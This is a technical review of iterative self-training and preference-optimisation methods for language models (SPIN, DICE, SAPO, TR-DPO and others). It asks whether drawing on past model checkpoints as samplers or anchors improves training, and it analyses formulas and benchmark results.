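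ReST-EM's target distribution is proportional to π_t(y) · r(y), where r is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If training matched this target exactly, the first round would remove all wrong solutions and the second would change nothing. Sampling from a mixture of past iterates would also make no difference, because every iterate would produce the correct solutions in the same proportions relative to each other. Later rounds help in practice because a model that has learned from some problems can solve others. An older iterate could be useful if it still solved problems that the latest one fails, but ReST-EM samples only from the latest.

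Most alignment tasks have no list of correct answers. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DICE, which takes its labels from two successive versions of the model. DICE scores a response by the log of the ratio of its probability under the latest version to its probability under the one before, so a response scores well if the previous round of training made it more likely. For each prompt, DICE samples 16 responses from the latest version, subtracts a length penalty from each score, and pairs the best response with the worst. DPO then trains on these pairs, with the latest version as the reference model.

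DICE also mixes in preference pairs from the dataset used for the model's first DPO training, which Chen and colleagues call experience replay. These pairs correspond to the original labelled examples that classic self-training keeps in step 4, and are not outputs of earlier iterates. With Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, two rounds of DICE raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 12.69% to 20.71%. An equal mix of old and new pairs did best over the two rounds, but replay made little difference in the first, where the win rate was 19.03% with it and 18.88% with new pairs alone. Training only on the old pairs, while resetting the anchor each round, gave 13.40% after the first round and 4.58% after the second. The same training did not harm a Llama 3 model, so the drop may be specific to Zephyr.

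### The analogy, role by role

The analogy to self-training is closest when the new model imitates the outputs of past versions. The solutions that pass ReST-EM's filter and the token probabilities of a past version used as a teacher are both pseudo-labels. Mean Teacher and temporal ensembling are therefore the closest precedents for learning from several past versions at once. In the self-rewarding loop and in DICE, the pseudo-label is a judgement about which of two responses is better.

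*ABC-Align* (2026) also classifies self-play fine-tuning as a method that uses a language model as a source of labels. However, self-play fine-tuning treats the past model's responses as the rejected ones, whereas classic self-training uses the model's own labels as training targets. Keeping only the model's most confident responses would be counterproductive if they were also its best, because training would make them less likely.

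An anchor produces no labels, so the analogy is looser, even though the formulas look alike. Mean Teacher and KL-regularised alignment both combine a training signal with a penalty for moving away from a past version. But for an unlabelled image, the penalty is the only signal, so the teacher's prediction in effect becomes the label. In alignment, every training response also has a reward or preference, and the anchor only limits how far the model follows it. That makes alignment closer to the last row of the table, where Mean Teacher had no advantage over the current network. Mean Teacher's success with few labels is therefore weak evidence that an averaged anchor would improve alignment.

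### Confirmation bias

A model that trains on its own wrong labels grows more confident in them and is likely to produce them again in the next round, a problem called confirmation bias. Tarvainen and Valpola explain that if the generated targets have too much weight, the penalty for contradicting them outweighs the penalty for misclassifying real examples, and the model stops learning anything new. For this reason, Laine and Aila raised the weight of their averaged targets slowly from zero over the first 80 epochs. When they raised it too fast, the network easily got stuck in a state where it did not classify the images meaningfully.

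*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) shows that image classifiers overfit to incorrect pseudo-labels without safeguards. Requiring a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every batch reduced the problem, as did mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. A confidence threshold alone gives less protection. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) reports that a language model's confidence in its own output can be unstable and too high, so the paper's method uses a separate verifier to select solutions.

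Averaging past versions helps only against mistakes they don't share. Suppose three versions each mislabel 20% of the examples. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 10.4% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is wrong 20%.

Laine and Aila tested temporal ensembling with corrupted labels, but only in the favourable case, where the errors are random. It lost almost no accuracy with half of the training labels randomized, and was still more than 90% accurate with 80% randomized.

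### Replacing old data or keeping it

Model collapse is the gradual decline of generative models trained on the output of their predecessors. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that collapse depends on whether each generation's data replace the earlier data or add to them. Their mathematical argument uses linear regression. The real labels are y = x · w* plus random noise, and the first model estimates w* from N examples with d features each. That model generates new labels for the same inputs, again with random noise, and the next model trains on these labels.

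Let ŵ_t be the weights of model t, and let e_t be the error that generation t's noise would cause in a model trained on that generation's data alone. If new data replace the old,

ŵ_t = ŵ_(t−1) + e_t

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up, and after t generations the expected squared error is t times that of the first model. If all data accumulate, model t trains on t datasets of equal size. The best fit to the first t − 1 of them is ŵ_(t−1), and the best fit to the new one is ŵ_(t−1) + e_t. Because the inputs are the same each time, the best fit to all of them is the weighted average:

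ŵ_t = ŵ_(t−1) + e_t/t

The squared error is now 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t² times that of the first model, a factor that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

The table gives the expected error as a multiple of the first model's, which is σ²d/(N − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance. The first three rows follow from formulas in Gerstgrasser et al., and the last comes from applying the same algebra to a sampler that draws only on past models.

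| Training data for model t | t = 10 | t = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest model's output | 10 | 100 |
| t times as much of the latest model's output | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Real data and the output of all earlier models | 1.55 | 1.63 |
| Output of all earlier models, without the real data | 2.54 | 2.63 |

A larger dataset accounts for only part of the benefit, since the error in the second row still grows without limit. In the last row, the first model's error is permanent because no real data remain to correct it, but the total stays below 2.65. Drawing N fresh examples from a uniform arithmetic mixture of all earlier models gives nearly the same result when N is much larger than d. But the mixture has to keep the oldest models, because the error grows by about 0.44 per generation if each model learns equally from the last two. If the teacher is an EMA of the weights, its error grows by (1 − ρ)²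 per generation.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, starting a new model from scratch in each generation. Test loss rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. In a similar experiment with generated faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

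Later work has disputed how reassuring this is, partly because researchers define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider collapse avoided if the error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts it as collapse if the error is much larger than the same amount of real data would give. Accumulation fails by that standard in the regression example, where its error is 1.55 and ten sets of real labels would reduce the error to 0.1. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop generalisation from improving. By contrast, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is unavoidable for Gaussian data under pure replacement but argues that even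 1% real data changes that result. These findings are compatible if old data keep the error bounded but cannot make synthetic data as useful as real data.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) includes repeated fine-tuning on a model's own output in the same loop, so the argument is relevant to iterative alignment. It supports sampling from all past iterates when the new model imitates their responses and the errors vary at random. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not filter their samples, and they measured success by closeness to the original data. Alignment selects responses to move the model away from π_0, so imitating unfiltered samples from a mixture of past models would hold it back.

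Selection can also introduce the same bias in every round. Suppose each new dataset shifts the best fit by a fixed amount b. If each dataset replaces the last, the total shift is 9b after ten generations and 99b after a hundred. If the datasets accumulate, it is 1.9b and 4.2b, which still grows without limit. The argument doesn't apply to past iterates used as anchors or as sources of rejected responses, because the new model does not copy their output.

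### Guarantees for self-rewarding

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* gives guarantees for a loop in which the latest iterate is the sampler, the anchor and the judge, with no older versions involved. The reward for a response is the model's own log-probability, log π_t(y|x), which is simpler than the written rubric that Yuan and colleagues used. For each prompt, call the response that a model considers most likely its top response. After T rounds with n response pairs each, the share of prompts on which π_T gives its top response a probability of 1 − δ or less is, up to logarithmic factors, at most about

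(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ_0/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

κ_0 is the average of one divided by the base policy's probability for its top response, so it is large when the base policy is unsure. The number c is the lowest probability that any iterate gives its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. With n = 10,000, c = 0.01 and κ_0 = 100, the two terms in the brackets are both 10 after one round. After three rounds, the second term has fallen to 0.9, so the quality of the starting model hardly matters any more.

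The theorem assumes that the model class contains the optimal policy, that c and γ stay above zero in every round, and that β is at most about 1/√n, so the KL penalty is weak. The condition on c is demanding for long responses. If each token of a 100-token top response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 0.00003. Ignoring γ and δ, n would have to exceed roughly 40,000 for the bound to fall below 1.

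A more basic limitation is that the theorem concerns the model's confidence in its top response, not whether that response is any good. With exact optimisation, each round gives

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t^(1 + 1/β)

In the three-response example, the base policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, although A has the lowest true reward. At β = 1, self-rewarding raises A's probability to 0.78 after one round and 0.94 after two. The model becomes more certain, as the theorem implies, but its average true reward falls. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* describes the theorem's result as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but that holds only if the flaw is uncertainty rather than a wrong top response.

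Sharpening can still raise accuracy when the most common answer is usually right. Singh and colleagues sampled 64 answers per MATH problem from the larger PaLM 2 base model, and the most frequent one was correct 44.02% of the time, compared with 41.9% for single answers after three rounds of ReST-EM. But adding older iterates to the anchor or the judge would not correct a model whose top response is wrong, because in the exact version of the loop, every iterate and any mixture of iterates ranks the responses in the same order as π_0.

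## Does mixing past iterates help in self-play fine-tuning?

Researchers have tested mixtures of past iterates most directly in self-play fine-tuning, where a model learns to prefer a dataset's answers to its own. The mixture generates the rejected answers.

### SPIN and its resting point

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the method as SPIN. In each round, the latest iterate π_t writes one answer y′ to each prompt x, and the dataset supplies another answer y. A copy of π_t then trains on the loss

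L = E[ ℓ( β log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − β log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x)) ) ]

where ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). This is the DPO loss with π_t as the anchor and the dataset's answer as the winner of every pair. The method needs no reward model and no human comparisons.

Let p be the distribution of the dataset's answers, and suppose the model is able to represent it. Chen and colleagues prove two things:

- If π_t = p, then π_t minimises the loss for every β, so training can stop there.
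- If π_t differs from p, there is some β for which π_t does not minimise the loss.

Both results follow from the expression inside ℓ, which we call D. When π_t = p, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so D averages zero for any new policy π. Because ℓ is convex, the average of ℓ(D) is then at least ℓ(0), and keeping π = π_t gives a loss of ℓ(0). When π_t differs from p, setting π = p gives D a positive average of β[KL(p ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ p)], which brings the loss below ℓ(0) for a small enough β.

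The resting point also limits how far the model can improve, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes SPIN as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that minimising the loss above amounts to minimising a KL divergence between the dataset and the model, and concludes that repeated rounds can't improve the model indefinitely.

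A second theorem gives the size of each step. If training minimises the loss exactly, then

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (p / π_t)^(1/β)

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The dataset gives A 80% of the time, and π_0 gives it 50% of the time. With β = 1, one round takes A to 80%, where it stays. With β = 2, A rises to 67% and then 74%. With β = 0.1, the first round takes A above 99.999% and the second takes it almost to zero. This happens because each round multiplies the log-ratio between model and dataset by 1 − 1/β, which is −9 when β = 0.1. Exact training converges only if β is above 0.5.

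Chen and colleagues nevertheless used β = 0.1 in their first three rounds. Each round consisted of only two passes over the data at a low learning rate, so training must have stopped far short of the exact minimum. They raised β to 5 for the fourth and last round.

### Old answers in SPIN's experiments

As written, SPIN's algorithm samples rejected answers only from the latest iterate, but its experiments used answers from the two latest iterates. Every round after the first combined 50,000 new answers with the 50,000 generated in the previous round.

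The step formula gives an idea of what the older answers do. With a sampler s that differs from the anchor, the exact solution becomes

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · (p / s)^(1/β)

Older answers are usually less like the dataset's, so p/s is further from 1 and the step is larger. In the example with β = 2, the second round takes A to 77% instead of 74%. With β = 1, π_1 already matches the dataset, but training against the old answers keeps changing the model. A goes to 90%, 86%, 77% and 75% in rounds 2 to 5 before it settles near 80%. In this idealised setting, mixing in old answers speeds up early learning but makes the model overshoot later, so it doesn't clearly stabilise training.

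The experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model that its developers had already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. SPIN then reused 50,000 prompts and answers from the same dataset, so the answers described as "human" in SPIN's theory were actually generated by another model. Chen and colleagues measured performance with the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages six tests: ARC (science questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns), GSM8K (school arithmetic), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and MMLU.

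The average benchmark score rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. GSM8K rose from 26.76 to 38.97 and TruthfulQA from 43.73 to 54.90, while MMLU fell from 60.92 to 59.99. One more epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the average to 57.23, and DPO with about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4 gave an average of 61.31. Training longer on the first round's answers was less effective than running a second round with new ones. The ablations varied the number of examples and epochs but did not test whether using old answers helps.

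*SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reran SPIN on the same starting model and dataset with rejected answers from the latest iterate only, which allows a rough comparison. The table averages the same six tests for both runs.

| Policy | Last two iterates as sampler (Chen and colleagues) | Latest iterate as sampler (*SPACE*) |
|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 58.14 | 57.39 |
| π_1 | 60.80 | 59.24 |
| π_2 | 62.12 | 60.46 |
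| π_3 | 62.97 | 61.18 |
| π_4 | 63.16 | 60.58 |

Rounds 2 and 3 together added 2.2 points with the old answers and 1.9 without them. This difference is smaller than the one in round 1, where the two procedures are the same but one run gained 2.7 points and the other 1.9. Old answers therefore made little visible difference up to round 3, even though they doubled the training set and the training time. In round 4, only the run with old answers still improved. But Chen and colleagues had also cut the learning rate to a fifth starting in round 3 and raised β fiftyfold in round 4, and either change would make a late decline less likely.

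### One, two or all past iterates

Alami and colleagues designed a more direct test, called α-SPIN. The history length h is the number of past iterates in the sampler. The anchor is a geometric mixture of the base policy and the latest iterate, which has weight α. They trained Gemma 2B on UltraChat with low-rank adapters for four epochs per round, using 50,000 pairs in the first round and 100,000 in each later one. Every sampler supplied the same number of pairs, so unlike in SPIN's experiments, the mixture had no extra data.

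They tried several values of α. Below 0.8, the iterates stayed too close to the base policy and their scores barely rose from round to round, so Alami and colleagues report results only for α = 0.95. These are the leaderboard scores:

| Test | Round 1, h = 1 | Round 1, h = 2 | Round 2, h = 1 | Round 2, h = 2 | Round 3, h = 1 | Round 3, h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 49.32 | 48.98 | 49.40 | 49.32 | 49.40 | 50.09 |
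| TruthfulQA | 33.15 | 33.00 | 33.14 | 33.20 | 33.31 | 33.86 |
| Winogrande | 65.98 | 65.35 | 65.82 | 66.22 | 65.82 | 66.22 |
| GSM8K | 18.20 | 19.33 | 17.66 | 20.39 | 18.12 | 21.23 |
| HellaSwag | 72.10 | 72.20 | 72.25 | 73.06 | 72.23 | 73.65 |
| MMLU | 41.03 | 41.01 | 41.13 | 40.93 | 40.93 | 40.54 |
| Average | 46.63 | 46.65 | 46.57 | 47.19 | 46.69 | 47.60 |

After three rounds, the two-iterate sampler scores 0.91 points higher on average than the one-iterate sampler. GSM8K accounts for more than half of the gap, and the two-iterate sampler's MMLU score is slightly lower.

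The first round shows how much noise to expect, because the base policy is the only past version at that stage and both settings use the same sampler and anchor. Their scores still differ by 1.1 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on Winogrande. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.1 points from the choice of problems alone. The final gap of 3.1 points is roughly two standard errors of the difference between two such scores, not counting variation between training runs.

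HellaSwag is better evidence, although its gap is smaller. It has about 10,000 questions, and the two settings were 0.1 points apart after the first round, 0.8 after the second and 1.4 after the third. The second iterate probably helped this model a little, but with one run per setting and three rounds, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

It's also doubtful that the benefit came from stability, which is how Alami and colleagues explain the use of two iterates. The average with h = 1 moved by only about 0.1 points over the three rounds, so that run stalled rather than swinging up and down. Steps that were too small could explain the stall, and older answers make the steps larger. A run with h = 1 and more epochs or a smaller β would help separate the two explanations.

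The full-history sampler draws equally from every trained iterate so far, imitating fictitious play, a game theory procedure in which a player responds to the average of an opponent's past moves. Alami and colleagues exclude the base policy from this average after the first round. The sampler therefore contains only π_1 in round 2, the same as h = 1, and π_1 and π_2 in round 3, the same as h = 2. It reaches further back than the two-iterate sampler only from round 4. This matches their advice to consider the full history from iteration 3, which is the fourth round because they count from zero.

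The results for the full history come from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades. With the blended anchor, the full history did slightly better in writing, humanities and STEM and slightly worse in reasoning. With SPIN's ordinary anchor, the gains were larger and were in writing, roleplay and STEM. When the two anchors were compared, the blend did better in humanities and STEM and about the same in mathematics, coding and extraction. MT-Bench has only ten questions in each domain, so small differences like these could easily be chance.

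*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2026) trains each new model on data from up to three past iterates. It trains π_3 on data from π_2, π_1 and π_0, and π_4 on data from π_3, π_2 and π_1, so the base policy, π_0, drops out in round 4. When π_0 and π_1 are both opponents, it also uses each as the anchor for a separate log-ratio reward, whereas SPIN measures every answer against the latest iterate.

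### A sampler with a short memory

In Self-Augmented Preference Optimization (SAPO), Yin and colleagues replace separate rounds with continuous updates. An EMA of the policy's weights rewrites part of a dataset answer, and the result goes into a queue to be used as a rejected answer. They argue that the EMA smooths out volatility from single updates, and that the queue creates a natural curriculum, with easy pairs early in training and harder ones later.

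In SAPO's experiments, this memory was short. Every two training steps, the EMA averaged its old value equally with the current policy, so 97% of its weight came from the last five updates, or about ten steps. The queue held 2,000 pairs and the dataset had about 7,600 examples, so the oldest pair was about a quarter of an epoch old in a four-epoch run. SAPO therefore tests a slight lag within one run rather than keeping checkpoints from several rounds.

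The experiments compare SAPO with three rounds of SPIN on two models, each with two losses, DPO and ORPO. ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning with a preference term and has no anchor. One of the tests, IFEval, checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum word count.

| Model and loss | Leaderboard, SPIN | Leaderboard, SAPO | IFEval, SPIN | IFEval, SAPO | MT-Bench, SPIN | MT-Bench, SAPO |
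|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | 65.24 | 67.36 | 48.34 | 50.39 | 6.96 | 7.45 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 59.51 | 65.07 | 44.68 | 57.60 | 6.84 | 7.15 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 64.38 | 65.21 | 45.90 | 48.28 | 7.32 | 7.38 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 64.57 | 64.68 | 38.65 | 44.60 | 7.00 | 7.38 |

SAPO leads everywhere in this table, but its largest lead is with Mistral and ORPO, where training with SPIN lowered the leaderboard average below the untrained model's 60.84. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPIN beat SAPO with Llama and ORPO, with a length-adjusted win rate of 14.85% against 9.72%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of past versions, because SAPO and SPIN differ in how they build rejected answers as well as in which model generates them.

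Yin and colleagues came closer to testing this with an ablation that trained Llama 3 with ORPO on answers sampled from the current policy, without the lag. The leaderboard average fell from 67.36 to 65.97 and IFEval from 50.39 to 36.73, while MT-Bench barely changed, at 7.49 against 7.45. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a drop of almost 14 points is far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. When the lagged sampler wrote whole answers instead of segments, the scores were 67.18, 52.00 and 7.32, in the same order, so the segments were not the main reason for the difference.

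This is the clearest sign in these experiments that slightly old answers can be safer than fresh ones. But plain ORPO, which used the dataset's own rejected answers, scored 49.69 on IFEval, so the lag mainly prevented damage that sampling from a fast-changing policy would have caused. The ablation removed the EMA and the queue together, so their separate effects are unknown.

Yin and colleagues also compared anchors for the DPO runs. With Llama, the leaderboard average was 64.45 for a fixed base policy, 64.81 for a regularly copied policy and 65.21 for an EMA. With Mistral, the three averages were within 0.3 points. The EMA was ahead on IFEval with both models, by 1.2 points over the copied policy with Llama and by 3.1 with Mistral.

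### When the gap closes

Two later papers, *SPACE* and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), start from the observation that SPIN's scores fall after a few rounds. Both attribute the drop to SPIN's loss, which rewards only the gap between the dataset's answer and the generated one. If the two answers are identical, the gap is zero for every policy, so the loss is constant and does not constrain the model.

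This argument holds for a single pair of identical answers but not for matching distributions, because two long answers sampled from the same distribution are almost never the same text. The fixed-point theorem implies that the expected loss then still has its unique minimum at π_t. The average gradient is zero at that point, so with a finite dataset, random variation in which answers were sampled could dominate the update. This is a more plausible reason for late declines.

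Both papers also found that a growing gap can hide a problem. In *SPACE*, SPIN lowered the rewards of both the dataset's answers and the generated ones, and the gap grew only because the generated answers' rewards fell faster. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that nearly half of its samples in SPIN's second round had a higher reward but a lower log-probability. SPIN's reward measures how far an answer's probability has moved from the anchor, so an answer that started out very unlikely can have a high reward and still be unlikely.

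SPACE, the method in the paper of that name, keeps the latest iterate as both sampler and anchor and uses no older versions. It treats each answer separately, as a classification problem: did it come from the dataset or from the model? With equal numbers of both, the loss is

L = −E[ log σ(r(y)) + log σ(−r(y′)) ], where r(y) = log π(y|x) − log π_t(y|x)

The first term raises the probability of the dataset's answers and the second lowers that of the generated ones, so the model can no longer easily reduce the loss by lowering both. Wang and colleagues prove that p is the exact minimum and that a model stays at p once it reaches it.

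T-SPIN, the method in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, does use an early version. Before training begins, the base policy writes one answer y_0 to each prompt. From the second round on, the loss ranks the dataset's answer above the latest iterate's and the latest iterate's above the base policy's:

L = E[ ℓ(log π(y|x) − log π(y′|x)) + 0.1 · ℓ(log π(y′|x) − log π(y_0|x)) ]

The base policy is thus a second sampler whose answers always rank last. It is a single early checkpoint, not a mixture of several iterates. The idea is that even when y′ has become as good as y, the model can still learn from the difference between y′ and y_0. Storing one answer per prompt takes little space, and dropping the anchor saves the memory a second model would need.

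The ranking assumes that the latest iterate always beats the base policy. If the model can no longer solve a problem that π_0 could solve, the second term pushes it further from the right answer. T-SPIN also has no anchor, so unlike SPIN, it can keep changing a model that already matches the dataset. In the two-answer example, suppose the latest iterate gives A 80% of the time, like the dataset, and the base policy gives it 50% of the time. Minimizing the T-SPIN loss exactly would then lower A to 54%. Limited training presumably keeps real models well away from that minimum.

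Both papers trained models on 50,000 UltraChat examples for five rounds. Each reports an average score across ten tests, but the two sets of tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a paper.

| Paper and model | Method | π_0 | π_1 | π_2 | π_3 | π_4 | π_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SPACE*, Mistral 7B | SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| *SPACE*, Mistral 7B | SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
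| *SPACE*, Zephyr 7B | SPIN | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
| *SPACE*, Zephyr 7B | SPACE | 44.88 | 47.42 | 48.06 | 48.46 | 48.69 | 49.00 |
| *Triplets*, Mistral 7B | SPIN | 42.51 | 42.60 | 42.52 | 42.30 | 41.30 | 42.32 |
| *Triplets*, Mistral 7B | T-SPIN | 42.51 | 42.71 | 43.32 | 43.56 | 44.90 | 45.02 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr 7B | SPIN | 38.56 | 40.07 | 39.84 | 41.14 | 40.92 | 40.62 |
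| *Triplets*, Zephyr 7B | T-SPIN without y_0 | 38.56 | 39.75 | 39.45 | 41.63 | 41.64 | 41.79 |
| *Triplets*, Zephyr 7B | T-SPIN | 38.56 | 39.75 | 42.56 | 42.79 | 43.23 | 43.47 |

The SPIN rows use rejected answers from the latest iterate alone. They show that performance can stall or decline under the algorithm as written, but they do not test the released version, which uses two iterates. Neither paper includes α-SPIN or any other mixture in these comparisons.

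Adding the base policy's answers, y_0, raised the final average by 1.68 points over the row without them. Most of the benefit appeared in round 2, when GSM8K was 40.64 with these answers and 29.89 without. By round 5 the GSM8K gap had shrunk to 2.6 points, and IFEval (31.08 with the answers, 23.20 without) accounted for almost half of the remaining difference in the average. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues restored the anchor while keeping all three answers, and the scores were lower in every round. T-SPIN's lead over SPIN therefore comes partly from the old answers and partly from removing the anchor.

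The two papers' SPIN baselines give an idea of how far to trust a difference of this size. On Mistral, the second-round GSM8K score is 39.67 in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* and 32.85 in *SPACE*. On Zephyr, the third-round scores are identical on all eight tests the papers share, but two rounds later IFEval is 22.88 in one and 11.75 in the other. That 11-point gap between two versions of the same baseline is larger than the final IFEval difference that y_0 made. T-SPIN's steady rise on both models is encouraging, but the ablation covers one model with one run per setting.

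The SPACE results also suggest that old answers aren't necessary for steady progress. SPACE has a different loss from T-SPIN and uses no answers from iterates before the latest, while T-SPIN keeps returning to the base policy's answers. After five rounds, both average 51.4 with Zephyr and 53.0 with Mistral on the seven tests their papers share besides IFEval. On IFEval, T-SPIN is well ahead with Zephyr, at 31.08 against 16.82, but only about a point ahead with Mistral. Nobody has yet combined SPACE's loss with a sampler that draws on several past iterates, which would show whether the mixture adds anything once the loss is stable.

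## Does averaging past checkpoints make a better anchor?

The self-play experiments mostly changed which model writes the rejected answers. Other experiments changed the anchor instead. Some only updated it as training proceeded, and a few built it by combining several checkpoints.

### Moving the anchor during one run

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, introduced TR-DPO. Like ordinary DPO, it trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, but it also updates the anchor's weights, θ_ref, along the way. It does so by one of two rules:

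- Soft update, after every training step: θ_ref ← ρ · θ_ref + (1 − ρ) · θ
- Hard update, after every τ steps: θ_ref ← θ

The soft rule sets the anchor to an exponential moving average of the policy's weights θ, and the hard rule sets it to a single recent version of the policy. With ρ = 1, the anchor never changes, which gives ordinary DPO.

Replacing the anchor during training is meant to reduce overoptimisation, in which a model gets worse as training takes it further from its starting point. In DPO, each pair's gradient has a weight of β · σ(−m), where m is the margin inside the loss. The margin starts at zero, so the weight starts at β/2 and shrinks as the margin grows. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, shifting it to responses that aren't in the data. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that training can no longer reverse this shift once the loss has flattened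 out. Replacing the anchor resets the margin to zero and restores the gradient.

The first test used a tiny recurrent network that could produce only nine sequences. The network was fine-tuned on three of them and then trained on one preference pair for 200 epochs, with 100 random seeds. Under ordinary DPO, some probability moved to sequences outside the pair. With either update rule, those sequences became less likely and the preferred sequence became more likely.

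The next tests used Pythia, an open family of models, and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. GPT-4 graded the 2.8-billion-parameter model's responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness. A moving anchor lets the policy move further from its starting point, so it might only have the same effect as lowering β. To test this, the researchers varied β and compared models at the same KL divergence from the starting point. Fixed-anchor and moving-anchor models got similar grades at low divergence, but as divergence grew, the fixed-anchor models' grades fell sooner.

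Head-to-head comparisons on 500 prompts were less consistent. GPT-4 judged DPO models of three sizes on the dialogues and on a summarisation task. Soft updates with ρ = 0.4 beat the fixed anchor in three of the six cases, and hard updates every 512 steps did so in five. Two of those five wins, both on summarisation, are hard to attribute to the anchor update. The summarisation data has 73,396 pairs, or about 573 steps at a batch size of 128. The anchor therefore changed only once, some 60 steps before the end, when the learning rate had dropped to about an eighth of its peak. The 2.8-billion-parameter model still won 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0%, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model won 49.4% and lost 41.0%, but much of both gaps is probably due to chance.

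The clearest gains came with Llama 3 8B. The table shows win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. "Base" is the pretrained model fine-tuned on UltraChat, and "Instruct" is Meta's own chat version.

| Anchor | AlpacaEval, Base | Arena-Hard, Base | AlpacaEval, Instruct | Arena-Hard, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
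| Soft update, ρ = 0.2 | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| Hard update, τ = 32 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the fixed-anchor figures from an earlier paper whose setup they copied, so small differences mean little, but the Base model's 9-point gain on AlpacaEval is too large to dismiss for that reason. Existing skills did not visibly suffer. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning questions, the three versions of the Base model averaged 71.2, 71.1 and 71.3.

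These results support moving the anchor, but not averaging past checkpoints into it. Soft and hard updates score about the same, even though hard updates do no averaging. At ρ = 0.2, the soft anchor contains little of the older checkpoints, because the current policy has 80% of the weight and the weighted average age of the checkpoints is a quarter of a step. The Base model did worse on AlpacaEval when older checkpoints had more weight, scoring 21.6% at ρ = 0.5 and 17.2% at ρ = 0.9.

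Age alone doesn't explain the pattern, though. At ρ = 0.9, the contents of the soft anchor are about nine steps old on average. A plain copy renewed every 16 steps is about eight steps old on average, but it scored 26.4%, making it a much better anchor. The reason is unclear. Training became unstable when the anchor was too fresh, either with ρ = 0.1 or with a copy renewed more often than every 16 steps.

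### Merging the checkpoints from every round

TR-DPO's anchors never reach back across rounds. Fu and Xue's method, TPMM-DPO, instead merges the checkpoints from every round into the next round's anchor. It learns the merging weights w_t by minimising

L(w) = −E[ log σ( β log π_merged(y_w|x) − β log π_merged(y_l|x) ) ] − λ · H(w), where H(w) = −Σ w_t log w_t

The first term alone tends to put all the weight on the checkpoint that most strongly favours the preferred responses. The entropy H(w) counteracts this because it is largest when the weights are equal.

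The final win rate rose from 63.0% at λ = 0 to 68.4% at λ = 0.1, then fell to 64.8% at λ = 0.5, where the weights were nearly uniform. Fu and Xue chose λ = 0.1 using the same win rates that they report in their main comparison, which probably overstates the benefit of the learned weights a little.

The experiments started from Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned on 10,000 preferred responses from the helpful part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. The first of three rounds used 12,000 human-labelled pairs. In later rounds, the current model wrote new responses to the training prompts, and the reward model UltraRM-13B scored them to form new pairs. The researchers then swapped the two labels in a random 10% of pairs to imitate annotation errors. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained models' responses with those of the fine-tuned starting model on 1,000 test prompts from the same dataset and 1,000 from the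 broader UltraFeedback collection.

| Anchor | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | UltraFeedback, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest iterate | 61.5 | 59.7 | 51.1 |
| Uniform average | 62.4 | 63.7 | 57.2 |
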